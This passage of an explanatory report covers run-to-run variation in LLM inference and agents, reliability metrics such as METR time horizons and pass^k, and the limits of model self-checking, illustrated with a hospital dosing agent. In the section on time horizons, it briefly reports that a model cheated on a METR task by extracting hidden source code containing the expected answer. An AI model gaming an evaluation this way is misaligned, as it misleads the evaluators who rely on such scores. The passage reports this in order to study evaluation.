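Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. A method called LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it in a multiplication, so all the arithmetic still has FP32 precision.

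Higher precision reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. With LayerCast, up to 3.4% of answers still differed between settings. For full FP32 on MATH500, Yuan and colleagues report 2.2% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix. Either figure is too high for an operator who needs every answer to be repeatable. But unlike batch-invariant kernels, higher precision also helps when the hardware changes, since the 12 settings included two types of GPU.

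### Checking and redoing

Gond and colleagues argue that batch-invariant kernels make every request pay for a property that only some requests need. In their method, LLM-42, the server generates text with the usual fast kernels and corrects it afterwards:

1. The server processes the prompt separately from other prompts, which makes the first token of the answer repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batches the traffic produces.
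3. It runs the model over these tokens again, in a block of fixed size. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same size, so this second pass gives the same result in every run.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, and discards the rest. It also replaces the cached data with the data from the second pass, because later tokens depend on it. Then it generates the next tokens from there.

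The second pass is fast because the server already has the tokens and can process them in parallel. It checks only whether the tokens are repeatable, so a wrong dose that the model produces every time would pass.

In one test, the server had to recompute about 7% of its tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and 46% with blocks of 256. Longer blocks lead to more recomputation because a mismatch near the start means discarding every token after it in the block. But short blocks leave much of the GPU idle during the second pass, so Gond and colleagues check short blocks from several requests together.

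The LLM-42 paper compares its system with the deterministic mode of SGLang, another open-source serving program, which relies on batch-invariant kernels. In bulk processing, SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its default mode. The slowdown was much greater when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. SGLang had to switch the entire batch to the slower kernels, and its output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 produced 911.

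Delays also grew under load. At 18 requests per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 seconds in its default mode. LLM-42 had less of an advantage when every request needed a repeatable answer, but it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the bulk tests. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and a 2025 version of SGLang.

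### What vLLM and SGLang support now

vLLM and SGLang now each have a mode for repeatable output, called batch-invariant in vLLM and deterministic in SGLang. SGLang also has a sampling function that makes the same draw for the same input and seed, so users of its deterministic mode can still use random sampling.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how well these modes work in vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. Batch size is only one of the things that can change as a server runs, so they varied four:

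- the other requests in the batch;
- whether the server reads a long prompt all at once or in pieces;
- whether the model generates a passage itself or receives the same passage as part of a prompt;
- whether the server reuses cached data from an earlier request.

They made 784 comparisons for each model and mode, checking each time whether all the logits matched to the last bit, and tested two alternative sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and Triton. The table shows the total number of matches across all four kinds of change.

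| Serving program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

For Llama, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with FlashAttention 3. For Gemma, every deterministic mode failed some comparisons of each kind, including those that changed only the batch. Qin and colleagues traced some of these failures to Gemma's use of attention over a limited window of nearby tokens. In FlashAttention 3, the longest text in the batch determines whether the kernel needs to apply the window, which in turn changes how it divides the sums.

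Comparing logits is a stricter test than comparing text, since most small changes in the logits don't change the output token. Qin and colleagues add that the mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, because a mode can be good enough for its intended use without passing all four kinds of test. But the hospital couldn't rely on a mode's name as evidence that its own model would give repeatable answers. It would have to test that model with the kernels and settings it planned to use.

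### Specifying and proving determinism

Qin and colleagues trace the gap to the lack of a formal definition of what deterministic inference requires from the whole system. Under their definition, if the model and server configuration are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state, including any seed, must produce logits that match to the last bit at every position both answers reach. This must hold regardless of the other requests, how the prompt is divided, or the state of the cache.

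Their own serving program, Vosti, meets this definition by choosing its kernels in advance. The choice can depend on the model and the hardware but never on the current traffic. Vosti also reuses cached data only after checking that exactly the same tokens produced it.

Tests can cover only some of the situations a server might encounter, so Qin and colleagues also wrote a two-part, computer-checked mathematical proof. The first part shows that scheduling and caching never change what the kernels receive for a given request, by proving that if all the cached data are correct before a step, they are still correct afterwards. The second part shows that, for a given token, a kernel performs the same operations on the same values in the same order whether the token is processed alone or in a batch.

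The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly and that some of the links between its two parts hold. It covers only models that run on a single GPU. It also took a lot of work, with about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of code in the main part of the program.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. In a simulated series of long conversations, it finished 1.14 to 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' default modes, so the stronger guarantee still reduces speed.

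### What identical output does not secure

All these guarantees apply only to a fixed set-up. Thinking Machines notes that even a standard matrix multiplication that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different result on another GPU or software version. Qin and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes of hardware, compiler, kernel settings or number format. When Conde and colleagues ran Janus-Pro on two types of GPU with the same prompts and seeds, none of the 100 pictures matched.

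A hospital that replaced a broken GPU with a newer type could therefore find that some doses had changed, even though the model and its settings were the same. It could keep identical spare parts and postpone software updates, but not indefinitely, because some updates fix security flaws. After any change it would need to repeat its tests, as Pan and colleagues recommend when an operator changes a model or a tool. Repeatable arithmetic also doesn't help if a nurse words the question differently, because the model receives a different input.

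Qin and colleagues acknowledge that identical output can also be wrong. A server that returned the same meaningless token for every request would satisfy their definition. A more realistic danger for the hospital is that the model scores a safe dose and a harmful one almost equally. Batch-invariant kernels would make it choose the same dose every time, but rounding could just as easily make that the harmful dose.

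Because the hospital runs its own model, it can read the logits. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could show how sensitive an answer is to rounding. A program could flag any dose whose first digits were only slightly more probable than the alternative and send it to a pharmacist. The program would miss wrong doses to which the model gives a probability close to 1.

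## Agents that act in many steps: how small differences grow

Suppose the hospital turns its dosing model into an agent that looks up the child's weight and blood results, finds the treatment guideline, checks for other medicines and drafts a prescription for a doctor to sign. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, the model gives the same output whenever it receives the same text. But two runs for the same child can still end in different prescriptions, because the model may receive different text after its first action.

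### What can change between runs

Whatever an action returns becomes part of the state for the next round, so a different result from a tool can change every later step. In one run the laboratory system might return the child's kidney results, and in another it might time out. The agent could try again, or take the error to mean that no results exist and carry on without them. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same mistake in a research assistant whose search fails.

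The time of a run can change what the agent finds, even when every tool works. At 9:00 the agent finds yesterday's blood test, but at 9:05 it finds one that the laboratory has just released. If the agent looks for the guideline online, the publisher may have revised it since the last run, or the search engine may list a different page first.

Stored memory carries differences from one task to the next. If the agent saves a note that a consultant preferred a lower dose for one child, its next run, for another child, starts with that note in its input. A test run can also leave something behind that changes the next run.

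The hospital might also run agents in parallel, with one checking for interactions between medicines while another calculates the dose. A warning from the first agent can affect the calculation only if it arrives before the second agent finishes, which can depend on something as trivial as network delay.

If the hospital buys access to a model instead of running its own, the provider can change the model. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name, and can later make that name refer to a newer version. The hospital's program stays the same, but the new weights produce different scores for the same text at every step, so saved tool results and a fixed seed won't restore the old behaviour.

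How much an agent varies between runs also depends on the service that runs the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical sequences of actions in more than 99% of runs. The runs began to vary only after Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. A provider that changed how it handles such settings could make an agent more or less variable without changing the model's weights.

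If the provider offers dated versions of a model, the hospital can request one to avoid unexpected changes until the provider withdraws that version. The hospital can also test the agent at regular intervals, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, because reliability can decline unnoticed as an agent's surroundings change. They advise varying the test conditions, for example by renaming data fields, rather than relying on a fixed set of tests. However, the hospital would also need to keep some cases the same to detect a change in the model itself. One changed answer would be weak evidence of this, because answers vary even when the model stays the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90%, the hospital would need about 430 runs before the change and 430 after it.

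All this makes failures hard to investigate. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that an agent's failures often come from interactions between the model, its memory and outside services, which can make them difficult to reproduce or trace.

### The arithmetic of many steps

The usual argument that agents are fragile starts by assuming that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that any error ruins the task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right with a probability of about 99.9%.

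But agents can correct some of their errors. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps would complete a 100-step task 61% of the time if it repaired half its errors, and 90% of the time if it repaired nine in ten. AI models have become able to complete longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, attributes this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

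An agent can only repair an error that leaves some sign. A badly written database query returns an error message, so the agent can rewrite the query. If the agent copies another child's weight into a dose calculation, it gets a plausible dose and no error message. Some errors also can't be undone, such as a wrong dose that a nurse has already given.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but all the errors fall in 1% of its tasks, where it misreads the request at the start and gets every step wrong. It then completes the other 99% of its tasks. The same average error rate per step can therefore produce a success rate of 37% or 99%, even if the agent never repairs a mistake.

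If an agent that has made no mistakes so far gets the next step right 99% of the time, its chance of 100 flawless steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, whether or not the errors are independent. This calculation doesn't work if the 99% is an average over all the steps in all runs, including runs that had already gone wrong.

### What a higher success rate costs

Testers can avoid these assumptions by measuring success on whole tasks, as METR does with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task around eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.

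METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. The 80% horizon is about 3 hours according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) and 4 hours according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam). Raising the model's success rate from 50% to 80% therefore requires limiting it to tasks no more than a quarter as long.

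The logistic curve gives a rough idea of what still higher success rates would cost. It can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^β,

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours, an 80% horizon of 3 hours makes β about 0.83, and one of 4 hours makes it exactly 1.

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 hours | Task length if it is 4 hours |
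|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and eight runs per task are too few to estimate a 99% success rate reliably. The 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is a lower bound. If the true value is longer and the 80% horizon is right, the curve is flatter and the 95% and 99% horizons would be even shorter. Safety equipment needs a success rate far above 99%.

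These horizons also test the simple formula. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The reported values are shorter, so the model fails more often on tasks of a few hours than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the model fails on some short ones.

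Newer values are hard to establish. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its current tasks included relatively few that the latest models couldn't complete. In June, METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol but found the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

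Horizons on everyday work may be much shorter. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, using data the companies published about their own staff's use of AI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its human task times on generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the field could be up to ten times as fast, by one estimate Naam cites.

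None of these figures applies directly to a hospital. METR's tasks involve software and research, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

### Succeeding every time

A measure called pass^k shows how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task, which a time horizon doesn't show because it is based on average success. Pass^k is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task in all of k separate attempts. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass^k for that task is p^k. Testers then average this value over all the tasks.

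Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or about 58%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the others has the same average and a pass^8 of 90%.

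Mehta cites a result from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 60% of single attempts, and its pass^8 was 25%. If the model had had a 60% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been under 2%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

Despite its similar notation, pass@k measures the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, pass@8 is 99.9%. This measure suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. A hospital gives each child one prescription, so it can benefit from eight attempts only if it can recognise a correct one.

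A high pass^k doesn't mean fewer failures overall. If each of the three agents with a 90% average drafted prescriptions for 1,000 different children from the same mix of cases, each would get about 100 wrong, but the third agent's failures would be easier to anticipate.

### How much agents vary in tests

Three studies from 2026, by Rabanser and colleagues, Mehta, and Yagubyan, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks to see how much the agents varied. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* uses office tasks such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting.

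| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs per task | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 165 from GAIA (web research and files), 26 from τ-bench (airline customer service) | 15 | 5 | 0 where the model allows it |
| Mehta | 200 questions that need facts from several articles | 4 | 10 | 0.7 |
| Yagubyan | 19 office tasks | 6 | 10 | 1.0 |

Mehta's agents searched a fixed collection of articles, and Yagubyan's used simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. Almost nothing outside the model could vary in either study, so an agent in real use, with live tools and a memory, would probably vary more.

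Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. This was true of all 15 models, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over that period accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score, which also includes robustness and how well agents predict their own success, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where agents must use the open web.

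Rabanser and colleagues use a strict consistency score, which partly explains the low values. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task has a p of 0.8 and scores only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so they attribute the variation to causes other than random sampling, such as server load. But reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran those models at the providers' defaults, where sampling is normally on. For these models, the study can't separate the effect of sampling from that of other causes.

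Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

Yagubyan measured two kinds of agreement between the agent's actions in different runs. The first compares the lists of tools that the agent used. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. The second compares the arguments, which are the details the agent gives each tool, such as a name or a date. At each step, Yagubyan divides the number of details that the two runs share by the number of distinct details in the two runs combined.

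Agreement averaged 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments across all 1,140 runs. Typically, agents used the same tools in the same order but gave them different arguments. The difference between the two scores partly comes from the scoring method. When two runs use different tools at a step, the argument score for that step is zero, so differences in tools lower both scores. Exact matching also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different arguments, even if the tool treats them the same.

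Yagubyan also found that agreement on tools was associated with success, while agreement on arguments was not. Agents completed 90% of their runs correctly when the tool score was at least 0.90, compared with 61% when it was lower. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

That conclusion would be dangerous in a hospital. Two runs of the dosing agent could use the same tools in the same order (look up the weight, find the guideline, calculate), but one could calculate 12 × 10 and the other 12 × 17.5. The tool score would be a perfect 1, although the doses would be 120 and 210 milligrams. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong arguments of this kind, the amounts in refunds and charges, were the most common violation of the rules they checked.

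Yagubyan's scoring rules also create part of the link between tools and success. They count a run as wrong if the agent leaves out a required tool, and leaving out a tool in some runs also lowers the tool score. The checks on arguments were looser and covered only the details that Yagubyan had chosen as important.

### Where runs part

The studies suggest that differences often start early. In Mehta's tests, Llama 3.1 70B's runs had diverged by the second step on half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama answered 72% of questions correctly when its runs diverged early and 86% when they diverged late. According to Mehta, the first search largely determines what follows, because an agent that retrieves the wrong article then reasons from it.

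Yagubyan reports that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps and suggests that a monitor could check only those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so few first differences could have come much later. On longer tasks, a monitor that stopped after two steps might miss far more.

Mehta also tested the four models on longer tasks, using 50 software problems and running each five times. GPT-5 took about 10 steps on average and Gemini 3 Pro about 82. The number of steps varied least for Claude and most for Llama, and the four models ranked in the same order of consistency as they had on the questions. This is some evidence that consistency is a lasting trait of a model, though it concerns only the length of the runs, not whether they succeeded.

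### When runs agree on a wrong answer

If correct answers came up consistently and wrong ones didn't, an operator could detect errors by running the agent several times. Mehta's results partly support this idea. In the table, a question is consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions and inconsistent if they used four or more.

| Model | Correct overall | Correct when consistent | Correct when inconsistent | Questions with consistent runs and a wrong answer |
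|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 5.5% |

Part of the gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent runs and correct answers. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness remained statistically significant for three models but disappeared for Claude.

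The last column, which matters most for safety, shows that the agent took much the same route each time and reached a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. Mehta looked at the 36 hardest questions and found 61 cases in which a model's runs were consistent. The scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne", but the rest were real errors. One person made these judgements, so the exact share is uncertain.

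Voting helps these agents so little because when an agent makes the same mistake in most of its runs, the majority answer is also wrong. Llama was right in 73.6% of single runs. If every question had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority vote over three runs would have been right about 83% of the time. It was actually right 75.6% of the time, and the other models gained less than one percentage point from voting.

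A stricter rule works better: the agent answers only when three runs agree, and otherwise passes the question to a person. Claude, GPT-5 and Llama then answer only 54% to 62% of the questions, but their accuracy on those rises to 87% or 88%. For Gemini, the rule raises accuracy by only about one point. A hospital that used this rule for prescriptions would leave roughly two fifths of the work to its pharmacists and still let through many wrong doses.

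The rule may also become less useful as models become more consistent. When Claude, the most consistent model, was wrong, its runs agreed closely in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for Llama. Disagreement was also a weaker warning of error for Claude than for the other three models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but there is a clear reason to expect one, since an agent whose runs never varied would never give this warning.

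In a small test of 20 questions with five runs each, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero reduced the average number of different action sequences per question from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini. Neither model's accuracy changed. Llama still averaged 2.3 different sequences at temperature zero, possibly because of the batch effects that also change the text of a single answer.

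The studies therefore support treating disagreement as a reason to stop an agent, but not treating agreement as a reason to trust it. They also show that a single test run provides little information. When Mehta simulated evaluations with one run per question, 29% of them ranked the four models differently from the full results. A hospital that compared two similar models this way could easily choose the worse one.

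### The same request in different words

So far the wording of the request has stayed the same. In practice, one nurse might write "Draft an antibiotic prescription for the child in bed 4" and another "Bed 4 needs an antibiotic, please write it up". Both want the same thing, but the two inputs differ, so the model can choose a different first action for each.

To test this, Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. They also made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and in separate runs changed the format of the data the tools returned. Most models handled the faults and new formats well. They differed much more in handling rewording, although the latest models were generally somewhat better than earlier ones.

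Rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline's booking system allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has limited consequences. On the open web, the agent may start a different search, read different pages and build on what it finds. The dosing agent would be safer in this respect if it could use only a few fixed tools.

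The score for rewording can hide changes to individual answers. It is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and rewording makes ten of those wrong and ten others right. The agent still gets 60 right and receives a perfect score, although one outcome in five has changed. If each task were a decision about a different child, ten children would now get a wrong decision because of the rewording.

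Clearer requests may help. In Yagubyan's study, agreement on arguments was 0.72 for clearly specified tasks and 0.52 for vague ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", though only four tasks were vague. Nurses at the hospital could fill in a form, which an ordinary program would turn into a request with fixed wording. The agent would still have to interpret the notes in the child's record, which doctors write in their own words.

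## How well models judge their own answers

The hospital needs to catch a wrong dose before it reaches a child. The model that produced the dose is the most convenient checker because it is already running and can read the same record, but its approval is useful only if the model approves a much larger share of correct doses than of incorrect ones.

### Forms of self-checking

Developers use several kinds of check, often in combination:

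- Review: after the model answers, the program asks it to look for mistakes and then to answer again with its own comments in view.
- Rechecking during reasoning: partway through its working, a reasoning model writes something like "wait, let me check that" and redoes a step.
- Voting: the program samples several answers and takes the most common one.
- Stated confidence: the model gives a percentage along with its answer.
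- A second model as judge: another model, or another copy of the same one, reads the answer and approves, rejects or scores it.

The model never examines an answer in voting, so voting does not catch mistakes that the model repeats, as happened in Mehta's tests. A second model is a separate checker, but it is still a language model giving a judgement, unlike a proof checker, a simulator or a rule-based program.

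### Why checking might be easier than solving

A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute, because you only have to look for repeated digits. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP, and nobody knows a quick way to solve the hardest of them. Many researchers expected language models to benefit from this difference between solving and checking, because a model that often failed to solve a problem might still recognise a wrong solution and try again.

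Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object that this argument is about algorithms. A program that checks a Sudoku goes through every row, column and box, whereas a language model generates the word "correct" the same way it generates any other word. If the model works largely by retrieving something close to its training text, the accuracy of its verdict may not depend on how many steps a proper check would take.

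A model can also check an answer using the same false belief that produced it. Suppose the guideline dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram, but the model has learned 17.5. For a 12-kilogram child, it answers 210 milligrams. When the nurse asks for a check, the model multiplies 12 by 17.5, gets 210 again and approves the dose. If the model had used the right rule but made a mistake in the multiplication, a second calculation would probably have exposed the error. Self-checking is therefore more likely to catch slips than false beliefs about the subject.

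*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raises the paradox of why a model that can recognise a wrong answer would give it in the first place. One possible explanation is that a model commits to each token before generating the rest, so an error may be easier to see once the answer is complete. Testing whether this happens in practice requires experiments.

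### What a check is worth

Suppose 80% of the dosing model's answers are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones (its false acceptance rate). Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right, and 760 of these pass. The other 200 are wrong, and 80 of these pass. Of the 840 answers that pass, 760, or about 90%, are right.

Now suppose the cases are harder and only 30% of the answers are right. Of the 300 right answers, 285 pass, and so do 280 of the 700 wrong ones. Only about 50% of the answers that pass are right, even though the checker is no worse than before.

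In general, if a is the share of answers that are right to begin with, t the share of right answers that pass, and f the false acceptance rate, then

share of passed answers that are right = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f).

The checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which here is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so odds of 4 to 1 become 9.5 to 1. To raise the probability that an answer is right from 80% to 99%, the checker would need a false acceptance rate of about 3.8%. To reach 99.9%, it would need about 0.38%.

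Asking again doesn't help as much as one might hope. Suppose the program discards each rejected answer and samples another until one passes. In the harder case, each attempt has a 28.5% chance of producing a right answer that passes, a 28% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and a 43.5% chance of rejection. After a rejection the next attempt has exactly the same chances. The probability of ending with a right answer is

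0.285 × (1 + 0.435 + 0.435² + …) = 0.285 / 0.565,

which is the same 50% as before. The nurse always gets an answer this way, but a passed answer is no more likely to be right.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to measure how much a checker improves accuracy. The paper defines "verifier gain" as the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The gain is about 10 percentage points in the first example and 20 in the second. When the researchers ran the procedure with up to ten attempts per question, the actual improvements followed the predicted ones closely.

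This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard, and resampling can do worse if some are harder than others. Suppose a model always answers 80% of questions correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong. After a single check, 90% of the answers that pass are right, because the check rejects many of the wrong ones. But if the program keeps asking until an answer passes, every question the model gets wrong eventually produces a wrong answer that passes, and accuracy falls back to 80%. The hospital would do better to send a rejected dose to a pharmacist than to ask the model for another.

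### The early tests

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that need several facts). They then repeated the experiment, using an answer key to stop the process as soon as the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

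| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-correction | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some of them had used an answer key in this way. The key prevents the model from replacing a right answer, which was the main problem otherwise. Without a key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on GSM8K about three times in four, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On a multiple-choice test, a key also lets the model find the right answer by elimination, as long as it doesn't repeat a wrong one.

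How much accuracy fell depended on how the request to review was worded. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version, initially scored 84% on CommonSenseQA. With one wording, its score fell to 74.5% after one round of review. With another, it was 83.5% after two rounds, a drop of one question out of 200. It is safer to conclude that reviewing its answers did not help this model than that it always did harm.

Huang and colleagues also compared voting with debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. A majority vote over nine sampled answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate that used the same number of answers scored 83.0%.

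Stechly and colleagues compared GPT-4's own checks with those of a sound checker, a program that accepts an answer if and only if it is right. They used four kinds of problem, with 100 problems of each kind:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible.
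- Blocksworld: plan a series of moves that stacks blocks in a given order.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning problems with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

In each of up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 proposed a solution and the checker either accepted it or returned criticism. In a simpler version, the program gave GPT-4 the original problem 15 times with no criticism and kept any solution that the sound checker accepted. The table again gives the percentage of problems solved.

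| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names the first error | Sound checker, 15 plain attempts | Majority vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four problems. It raised the score in Blocksworld, but by less than the sound checker did. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism mattered little, and that most of the benefit came from making many guesses and having a checker that could recognise a correct one. The results on the other three problems fit this conclusion, but in Blocksworld the score was 60% when the feedback was only "wrong" and 87% when it included the first error.

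A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts shows why graph colouring went so badly. GPT-4 judged 500 proposed colourings, 118 of them right, and accepted only five of the right ones. It also accepted 25 of the wrong ones, so a colouring it accepted was, if anything, less likely to be right than one it rejected. Yet 72% of its verdicts were correct, because most of the colourings were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. A program that rejected every colouring would have scored 76%, so the accuracy of a checker's verdicts is a poor measure of its usefulness.

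### Errors in the model's own words

These failures may occur because the model lacks the knowledge to see that an answer is wrong, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the other, Tsui writes "The answer is 3." into the model's reply and lets the model continue. One model corrected the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

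Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply / accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when errors are in its own reply rather than in the user's message. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, while Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

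Models may have this blind spot because their training text contains few replies that correct an earlier error, which makes them unlikely to generate such replies. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. The typical example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two collections generated by reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% without further training.

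The hospital could use this by presenting the dose to the model as a colleague's suggestion, but the benefit would probably be small. When Tsui put errors the models had made themselves in the user's message, instead of errors inserted for the test, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Tsui's main test also contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often a prompt like "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one.

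### Reasoning models that check as they go

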